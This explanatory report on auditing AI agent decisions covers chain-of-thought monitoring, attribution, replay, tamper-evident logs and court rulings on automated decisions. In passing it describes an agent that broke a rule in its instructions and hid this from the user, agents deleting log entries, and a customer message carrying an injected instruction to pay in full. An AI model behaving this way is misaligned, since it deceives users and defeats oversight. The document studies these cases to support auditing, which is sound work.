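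Korbak and colleagues, researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes, took a more favourable view in 2025. They call monitoring chains of thought a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They expect it to miss some misbehaviour, as every other method does, but argue that models often have to reason in text to do difficult tasks and sometimes reveal harmful intentions in that text. They consider the opportunity fragile because changes in training or design could remove it, and they urge developers to take this into account.

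The two positions are compatible, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text explains a decision, while Korbak and colleagues ask whether it can help catch misbehaviour. A monitor can succeed by finding a single incriminating sentence. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents had it been running. An auditor who has to explain the refund needs more than one revealing sentence, so Barez and colleagues' standard is the right one for that purpose. Developments at OpenAI and Google since then support the warning that the evidence is fragile.

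### Admission and silence

The experiments suggest that an auditor should treat what the reasoning contains differently from what it omits. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the note influenced the refund. Let *m* be the chance that the reasoning cites the note as a reason if it did influence the refund, and *f* the chance that it does so if the note had no influence. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the note mattered is then

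m / (m + f) if the reasoning cites the note,

(1 − m) / ((1 − m) + (1 − f)) if it doesn't.

The table assumes that *f* is 2%, which is an invented figure.

| Chance of citing a real influence (*m*) | Chance the note mattered, if cited | Chance the note mattered, if not cited |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93% | 43% |
| 60% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 98% | 9% |

The first row uses the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned simple hints. At that rate, an admission raises the auditor's estimate from 50% to 93%, but silence lowers it only to 43%. Silence is good evidence of no influence only when the model would almost certainly have mentioned a real one. METR's results suggest that this holds for influences a model needs several steps of written reasoning to act on, but the refund decision doesn't seem to need any.

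The value of an admission depends on *f*, the chance of a false mention, which hint experiments rarely measure. If the model cited the note 20% of the time when it had no influence, an admission would raise the estimated probability of influence to only 56%. False mentions are probably more likely for reasons that sound good. A model is likely to mention a six-day delay whether or not it affected the decision, because people who justify refunds usually mention delays. It is less likely to write that a refund would earn a high rating unless the rating influenced the decision. An auditor should therefore give more weight to reasons in a chain of thought that sound bad than to those that sound good.

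An admission can also show what information the model had taken into account. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected tool result. In its reasoning, the agent identified a rule in its instructions and a way to comply with it. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user, and reasoned about hiding it. The reasoning shows that the agent had not overlooked the rule, which would be hard to establish from its actions alone. The instructions and tool calls would show the breach just as clearly without the reasoning.

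### Checking the reasoning with attribution

Attribution can test whether an agent's action depended on its chain of thought and whether the action depended on something the chain of thought omits.

For the first test, an auditor can apply leave-one-out to each sentence of the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did something similar when they cut the reasoning short. If removing a sentence makes a refund much less likely, that shows the model used the sentence. If the chance of a refund doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached the same conclusion in more than one way. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have used it and also remembered the answer.

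The second test compares the attribution scores of the original inputs with the inputs that the reasoning cites. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included a false step to reach 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that the hint had produced the answer and that the written steps had little effect on it. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers also compared the model's internal calculations with its own account of them. In both cases, attribution exposed a false account that sounded reasonable. But both were short math problems, and the researchers could examine the model's internal activity. Neither case shows how often the method would work on an agent's trajectory.

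An auditor who has only a proxy model has weaker evidence, because the proxy may rely on a sentence that the acting model did not use. If the provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, scoring the summary's sentences cannot show what the acting model used.

Even with full access, the second test can fail if the auditor leaves the original reasoning in place. The reasoning may get most of the credit that belongs to the note, and so look complete. To find the note's full effect, the auditor has to remove the note and let the model write its reasoning again.

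## Can an explanation be tested by rerunning the agent, and what must be recorded?

Removing the note and letting the model write its reasoning again is a form of replay, in which the auditor restores the agent's recorded state at one step and runs the agent forward from there, with or without a change. Replay tests an explanation more directly than ranking the steps of a finished run, because the auditor sees what the agent does without the suspected cause. But it requires a much better record, and the acting model must still be available.

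### Running the agent again from one step

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, sets out the procedure. The state at a step is everything the model decides from, namely its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the full message history. The auditor restores this state, changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Because the agent may act differently each time, the auditor does this many times and counts how often the bad outcome recurs. If the original run ended badly, then

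effect of step k = 1 − P(bad outcome | change at step k)

Shah allows five kinds of change: the auditor can resample the decision, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model. When the auditor resamples, the model chooses again from the same input, so the result shows how easily the run could have gone differently from that point.

Shah's example also involves a refund. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and pay in full. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. Blaming the tool call would be a mistake because it only carries out the decision the agent made one step earlier.

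After the auditor redraws an early step, the agent must take every later step again too, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. The counts below, for the refund with the stored note, are invented on the assumption that the agent is likely to pay only if it has read both the note and the delay notice.

| Change to the history | What the model does again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|---|
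| None | Lookup, reasoning and refund decision | 45 of 50 |
| None | Reasoning and refund decision | 45 of 50 |
| None | Refund decision only | 50 of 50 |
| Note deleted | Refund decision only | 48 of 50 |
| Note deleted | Reasoning and refund decision | 5 of 50 |
| Delay notice deleted | Reasoning and refund decision | 5 of 50 |

Redrawing the lookup prevents five refunds in 50 reruns, but only because the model then writes its reasoning again. Shah handles this with a "point of commitment" rule, which attributes the outcome to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the reasoning, since the agent always issues the refund once it has written that reasoning. The result depends on the number of reruns. With only ten, there is a 35% chance that all would end in a refund, and the rule would then identify no point of commitment.

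Redrawing the reasoning is also a poor way to reveal a cause that works reliably. The note and the delay notice together make a refund so likely that redrawing prevents only five of 50. The more reliably a note steers an agent, the smaller the effect of redrawing. An auditor of the refund should therefore edit the history and use the redrawn runs as a control group. Compared with those runs, deleting the note prevents 40 refunds if the model writes new reasoning, but only two if the original reasoning stays in place.

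### When two steps are jointly at fault

The point-of-commitment rule identifies only one step, even if two were necessary for the failure. Shah therefore also computes Shapley values for steps. The payoff of a set of steps is the chance of a bad outcome when the agent repeats its original actions at those steps and resamples its actions at all the others.

To check the method, Shah built an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for the third. The three estimates added up to 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91.

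That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, because 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The simpler method would give the earlier step an effect of 0.91, because redrawing it also redraws the later step and lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09. It would give the later step an effect of 0.70, because redrawing only that step lowers the chance to 0.30. These effects add up to 1.61, far more than the 0.91 to be explained. The point-of-commitment rule would attribute the bad outcome to the later step alone. Exact Shapley values give each step 0.455.

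The test shows that the calculation works when the causes are simple and known, but not how often the method would find the right step in a real failure. Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases, and the demonstrations used mocked tools, which return prepared results. Tools with real side effects, such as payments, are outside the method's scope.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses reruns to find the smallest change that makes a failed run succeed. It replaces a step with an alternative and runs the later steps again. This helps a developer, but an auditor should be careful with the result, because changing any one of several steps might have made the run succeed, including steps at which the agent did nothing wrong.

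### Identical requests, different answers

A model hosted on a provider's servers can answer the same request differently each time, even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

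The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects that order, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that token.

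Thinking Machines, an AI company, rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on group size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that reusing stored calculations for the start of a text can also change the answer, even when the server handles one request at a time.

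An auditor outside the provider can't fix any of this, and may not be able to choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set it for GPT-5. The probabilities also vary, which affects attribution scores. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that GPT-4.1's probabilities fluctuated over two weeks when the prompt was the single letter "x".

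A causal test can tolerate some of this variation. Shah's method, for example, compares rates over many runs, so no run has to repeat exactly. Shah also reports how often the replayed model takes the recorded action, which shows how closely the replay resembles the original. A model on the auditor's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, repeated its actions exactly.

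An auditor may learn little from comparing one run with one rerun. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated each of 54 successful runs by groups of cooperating agents three times, with the same settings and at temperature zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed. If an auditor had deleted a component from one of these runs, rerun it once and seen it fail, the failure would have been almost no evidence that the component mattered, because the run could easily have failed with the component in place.

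A rerun can also succeed without removing the cause of the failure. In one of their cases, agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, but couldn't extract the data from the web pages. In one rerun, the agents gave the accepted answer of 30% but said they had relied on general historical patterns.

### Replaying from the record

Luan and colleagues also measured how often a failure could be reproduced, using 536 failed runs on web tasks. Restarting the task reproduced the failure in 68% of attempts, while restoring the recorded run up to the failing step and continuing from there reproduced it in 81%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay preserved two or three steps, and 26 when it preserved nine or more. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested that it was wrong in about 3% of cases.

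To restore a run, software can store every answer the agent received and return it when the agent repeats the request. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) matches requests by their hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full text. With every answer stored, the run replays identically without calling the model. This is a good check on the record, but it provides no evidence of influence because the model makes no new decisions.

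A causal test needs recorded answers before the change and live ones after it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses a similar combination to test changes to an agent's software, replaying some steps from the record and running the rest live. This caught every deliberately faulty version of a tool that let the recorded unsafe action through, while replaying every step caught none. The tests covered only six recorded failures and used simulated model calls.

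Once the agent departs from its original path, the record no longer contains the results it needs. Without the note, the agent might look up the customer's earlier complaints, which it didn't do in the original run. The auditor then has to query the shop's live database, which may have changed, or make up a result. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run. The auditor also has to disconnect the refund tool, or each rerun could pay the customer another $80.

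People are part of the agent's surroundings too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, but a real user might have responded differently to the changed reply.

The model may have changed as well. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats a rerun a month later as a new experiment because hosted models change over time. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) recommends recording both the model name the software requested and the one the provider reported, since the requested name may not refer to a stable model. If the provider has retired the version that paid the refund, a rerun on its successor is evidence about the successor. An auditor who expects a dispute should run the tests early or ask the provider to preserve the model.

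The cost of rerunning an agent depends on how much the auditor wants to know. Chaduvula and colleagues' 50 airline runs with o4-mini cost $11.36, or about 23 cents each. At that price, the 300 reruns in the refund table would cost about $68. Estimating Shapley values for the six components before the refund would cost about $1,600, assuming 20 random orders and 50 runs for each set of components. That is far too much to spend on auditing an $80 refund, but it would be reasonable for a serious incident, even if longer runs by larger models cost many times more.

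### Five conditions for a usable record

Nian and colleagues derive five conditions from the verdict an audit must reach. If any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or can't be trusted.

| Condition | What the record must contain | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Every action relevant to the policy, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The order number the agent looked up, the result, and the amount it paid |
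| Lifecycle coverage | Retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers | Whether the agent first tried to pay more and a limit stopped it |
| Policy checkability | Every fact that the rules refer to | Days overdue, the customer's request, any supervisor's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain of people and systems behind the action | Who deployed the agent, and what wrote the note |
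| Evidence integrity | Protection against undetected changes | Linked and signed entries |

Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field can make a rule undecidable if none of the recorded steps that could help decide the rule contains that field. They say this is not a deep result.

The proof assumes that the rule always needs the field, but the shop's policy needs an approval field only for exceptions. If a parcel is twelve days overdue and the customer has asked for a refund, the policy allows the refund with or without approval. The result also covers only rules that a machine can check, which excludes rules like "treat customers fairly".

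Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of log integrity. At the first level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. The second allows new entries but no deletion or reordering. At the third, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. At the fourth, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

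They tested this level with their own software, which intercepts each tool call, scans it for risks, applies the operator's rules and writes a signed, hash-linked entry. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no longer than about 23 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, since a call to a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds. They haven't yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system.

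Most of that delay probably comes from the scanning and checking. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026; a different Shah) cites a system whose hash-linked entries add only about 0.05 milliseconds each, so delay is a weak objection to tamper-evident records.

Shah and Kathrotia's design protects the record from the agent and from attackers who feed it false content, but not from an operator who can rewrite the store. In a dispute over the refund, the operator is the shop. If it holds the signing keys, it could alter an entry, recalculate all the later hashes and sign them again. One remedy is to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outsider, and one system that Shah and Kathrotia describe can publish it on a public ledger. This would not reveal an entry that was false when the shop first wrote it.

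### What ordinary logs leave out

Most logs record prompts and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia argue that important failures happen elsewhere, when the scaffold moves text between the model's context, its memory and the outside world. In long runs, for example, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary. In one study they cite, such summaries kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

Memory systems can lose information in a similar way when they merge entries. In 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model, merging kept a claim but dropped limits on how the agent could use it. The refund note may have been shortened this way from an entry saying that customers whose parcels were lost gave high ratings after a refund. An ordinary log would show only the shortened note that the agent read.

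Replay can also be inaccurate if the record omits the internal calculations that servers keep from earlier text to save time. These calculations can remain after the agent abandons a line of work and the scaffold deletes the text. In another study, they changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was no longer in the request. An auditor who restored the full text of such a request would still not reproduce the state in which the model decided.

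Researchers checked existing agent logs against general rules. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times, so the check flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in 120 runs to measure the value of fuller records. Full records were enough to identify the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls and 10.8% for a standard tracing format. When they removed the links between each piece of text and its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. They chose faults that their records were designed to capture, so the gap would probably be smaller for real failures.

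Some actions may not appear in any log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) reports that ordinary logging software loses entries without tampering, and that agents have deleted entries. It estimates the number of missing actions from the overlap between separate records, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching, marking and catching again. In 277 test runs, the estimated range contained the true number 269 times when the calculation included a record of the system's final state, but only ten times when it used two logs alone. For refunds, the payment company's ledger could be the extra record.

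Users of commercial agents often see much less. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached a limit. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs. Companies may keep better internal logs than they document, but an outsider can't plan an audit that relies on them.

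*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including "the influence of retrieved information on decisions". Software can't log that influence directly. Someone has to measure it, for example by rerunning the agent without the retrieved information.

A replay therefore needs more than the facts used to judge compliance. The software described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* stores the complete request to the model at each step, the definitions of all tools, and how the agent selected and changed each memory. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose passwords and private records to people who don't need them.

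Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping hashes and labels in the main record and the full text in a restricted store. The shop could then delete the text after a fixed period and still prove that it had not altered the remaining entries. But a replay needs the full text, so it would be impossible after the deletion.

### The minimal explanation packet

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation should always come with the evidence and context behind it and signs of how reliable it is. They call this a minimal explanation packet. For an agent, the reliability signs can include rule violations found in the log and whether replays give consistent results. The researchers report rule checks on agents but no replays, so including replay results in the packet is still a proposal.

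For the refund, using the invented counts from earlier, a packet might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent paid because it had read both the note about ratings and the delay notice. Without either one, it would probably not have paid. |
| Evidence | The full request to the model at each step, the lookup and refund calls with their results, the history of the note, the model version, and a hash deposited with an outsider |
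| Reliability | Refunds in 45 of 50 reruns with nothing changed, 5 of 50 without the note, and 5 of 50 without the delay notice. The model wrote its reasoning afresh each time. The lookup and payment tools were mocked. |

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the refund rate is 79% to 96% with the note and 4% to 21% without it. The packet should also list any other tests the shop ran.

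The packet should also include the finding on compliance, which requires the policy, the customer's message, the number of days overdue and the approval field, but no reruns. If the provider had retired the model before anyone reran it, the packet could still establish a breach, but its explanation of why the agent paid would be an untested hypothesis.

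## What have courts accepted as an explanation of an automated decision?

The best-known rulings on automated decisions concern systems simpler than agents, such as credit scores, fraud checks on drivers and computer ratings of teachers. The people affected wanted to know why a decision had gone against them, whether the data and arithmetic were right, or who would pay for a mistake; they were not asking for attribution scores. The explanation each court required depended on which of these questions it had to decide.

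### The reasons actually applied

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

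The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding, and scholars disagreed for years about whether there was a right to one. Metikoš (2023) cites a paper whose title states that there is not. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation".

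The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment and found that she was not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It lost but gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment.

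The agency told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. But she had been refused the contract because of an assessment that reached the opposite result.

A Viennese court then had to decide exactly what information the agency had to give her. It appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule over twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

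The CJEU, by contrast, held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated to explain.

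By this standard, a shop that sent its customer an agent's complete trajectory would not have explained the decision, because the trajectory is a detailed description of every step. An auditor, however, needs the complete trajectory.

The ruling also suggests that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept as sufficient a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the agency might say that CK would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years longer. An auditor can test this counterfactual by changing the fact and running the system again. Shapley values don't provide such a counterfactual, because an auditor can't tell from them whether removing the note would have stopped the refund.

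The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The agency's reference to equal weights was easy to understand and may have sounded fair, but the CJEU held that the agency had to explain how its actual assessment had reached a different result.

It is less clear how CK could find out whether a new explanation was true. The Viennese court had warned that her right would be "meaningless and useless" if she couldn't check, since any company could then supply false information. The CJEU replied that she could check her personal data under the ordinary right of access. It did not adopt the expert's list or say in its answer that an explanation must contain enough for the recipient to verify it.

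The CJEU's treatment of trade secrets partly fills this gap. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides, case by case, how much the person affected may see. A judge may therefore see more than that person does. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion. The ruling concerns access to information, and the CJEU did not address whether a judge could also demand the chance to run the model.

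### Whether the software made the decision

A company can avoid these duties if a person, or another company, made the decision. The CJEU limited this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its methods only in broad terms, according to the law firm William Fry. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

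According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, OQ would have had no effective right to an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* adds that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal.

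The German court had to find out how much a lender relied on a model. It could look at how often the lender had approved people with poor scores or refused people with good ones. Attribution methods don't usually address this question, because they measure how much a model depended on its inputs.

Drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam courts. Uber had told four drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. In 2021, the first court to hear the Uber case accepted the company's statement that its employees had made these decisions, so the drivers had no right to information about the algorithm. The drivers had not contested the statement, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). In the Ola case,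 the court found that a decision was fully automated and ordered the company to explain it, which EU Law Analysis describes as the first ruling of its kind.

The appeal court found largely for the drivers in April 2023 (Lomas, 2023, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*). It considered the human involvement in Uber's account closures little more than symbolic. A related ruling dealt with how Uber matched drivers to passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. According to WageIndicator's summary of that ruling, *April 2023*, the information given to a driver must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

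The appeal court also rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain an algorithmic decision (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Uber still did not comply fully, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

An operator may therefore still be subject to Article 22 even if an employee approves everything its agent proposes. A court could ask how long each approval took, what the employee read and how often they disagreed with the agent. The audit record would need to contain those facts, which no analysis of the model could replace.

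Many of an agent's actions will also fall outside Article 22 because they don't affect anyone seriously enough. Refusing an $80 refund might be too minor. The threshold may not be very high, though, since the CJEU decided CK's case without questioning whether losing a €10 contract was significant.

### Scores that nobody could check

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. People there have challenged automated scores under the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to treat people fairly before taking away their liberty or property. Two well-known rulings reached different results.

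Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sentenced him had seen a report that rated him as high risk. The report came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer kept secret how the program weighted different factors. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated it.

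The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that much of the score came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, so he could check the inputs even though he couldn't check the formula. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores if the score did not determine the sentence. But it required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the formula was secret, that the scores described groups rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the program classified minority offenders.

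The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. This is a leave-one-out claim that rests only on the judge's word, because nobody can restore a judge's state of mind and run the hearing again. If the record is good enough, an auditor can restore a model's state and rerun its decision with a component removed. A company that merely asserts that its agent would have acted the same way without that component is offering a court weaker evidence than it could have produced.

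The teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) did better. The district rated them with software that compared their pupils' test results with expected progress, and it could dismiss teachers with low ratings. The software company treated the code as a trade secret. The teachers' expert had much more access than any individual teacher would have had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district would not quickly correct a wrong score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which could have changed other teachers' scores.

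The federal court held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. It did not find that the scores were inaccurate. It also said that if a public employer's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to end the policy rather than publish the trade secret. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while the scores remained unverifiable.

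Less depended on the score in Wisconsin, where the court treated it as one consideration among several, than in Houston, where a teacher could lose their job over it. The Houston teachers also had an expert who had tried and failed to reproduce the scores, which is more persuasive than a general complaint about secrecy.

Attribution would not have let the teachers check their ratings. It might have shown that three pupils' results had lowered a teacher's rating, but not whether the rating was calculated correctly, because inputs influence a miscalculated rating too. To check that, the teacher needed the correct data and a way to repeat the calculation. Checking an agent's decision similarly requires a complete record and access to the model version that made it.

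### Liability without an explanation

Some disputes don't require any account of how the software works. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said the reduction was not available after travel. The passenger bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused.

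British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers.

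Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal didn't need any. The passenger's screenshot of the conversation showed what the chatbot had said, and the airline's own web page showed that this was wrong. The tribunal still had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care and whether the passenger had reasonably relied on the answer. Knowing which words in the passenger's question had led to the false answer would not have settled either issue.

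This tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and other claims may depend on what a company knew or intended. But the case shows that when the harm comes from what an agent said or did, an audit may need little more than a record of it. If the refund agent had promised a customer $80 and the shop had refused to pay, the customer would have needed the message much more than an explanation of why the agent sent it.

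A company might still want technical evidence that it took reasonable care. The most relevant evidence would be tests from before the incident and the company's response to any failures. Attribution scores computed afterwards for one bad answer are only weak evidence of reasonable care.

### Attribution as expert evidence

Even when influence matters, a court has to decide whether to admit the analysis. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

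In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors judges can consider when assessing a method: whether it can be tested and has been, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong results, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges can apply these factors flexibly. Some states, including New York, instead use an older test that depends mainly on general acceptance.

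SHAP and LIME would do well on some of these points because researchers have published and tested both methods extensively, and many data scientists use them. But a method can be reliable for one question and not for another, so a judge would have to ask what the expert was using it to prove. SHAP's mathematical guarantees support a statement about how a payoff divides among components, but not the statement that the agent would have refused the refund without the note.

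Error rates are a more serious weakness. In the largest test on agents' trajectories, leave-one-out failed to rank the labelled cause first nearly half the time, and an expert who relied on it would have to disclose that error rate to the court.

No agreed standards exist for dividing a trajectory into components or choosing what to compare it with, and a lawyer could ask how many versions the expert tried. If the expert used a proxy model, the lawyer could object that the scores apply to a model that never handled the refund. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

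Rerunning the acting model with and without the note should be easier to defend. Another expert could repeat the test, the uncertainty is easy to calculate, and the conclusion follows directly from the comparison. The other side could still object that the reruns used mocked tools or that the provider had changed the model.

### Evidence that a machine produced

Rule 702 governs expert testimony, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone submits a machine's conclusion without an expert, for instance through an employee who pressed a button and printed the result. Proposed Rule 707 was meant to cover such evidence. Its original version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments.

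The proposed rule is not in force, and officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. A committee of the federal judiciary approved the rule for public comment in June 2025. After the comments, the advisory committee that had drafted it decided in May 2026 not to recommend it for the time being. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. In June, the judiciary's standing committee took no action, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

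One reason for the delay is disagreement about whether the problem exists. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), a witness reported searching the case law in January 2026 and finding no example of a party trying to present AI evidence without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already doing so, especially in criminal cases. Judge Jesse Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes both positions and sets out a revised draft.

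The revised rule covers only artificial intelligence and would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

The draft note that accompanies the rule suggests that, even without the rule, judges might ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting studies that show a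 low error rate, so a good record of accuracy can partly replace an explanation.

The revised rule would not apply to most of the evidence about an agent's action. If a customer sues over something an agent did, the action is the subject of the dispute and isn't offered as an expert opinion. The rule would apply if the shop gave the log to another language model, asked it which step had caused the refund, and submitted the answer as evidence without an expert. Such answers were often wrong in the A3Bench comparison.

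The log itself has to pass a lower test, which is that the party offering it must show it is authentic, meaning it is what they claim it is. One way to do this, under Rule 901(b)(9), is with evidence that a system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. The difference matters for agents because an authentic log may still contain a false tool result or misleading reasoning. Furman also points out that nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so a lawyer can't test an agent's written reasons by questioning it in court.

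### Would an attribution score be enough?

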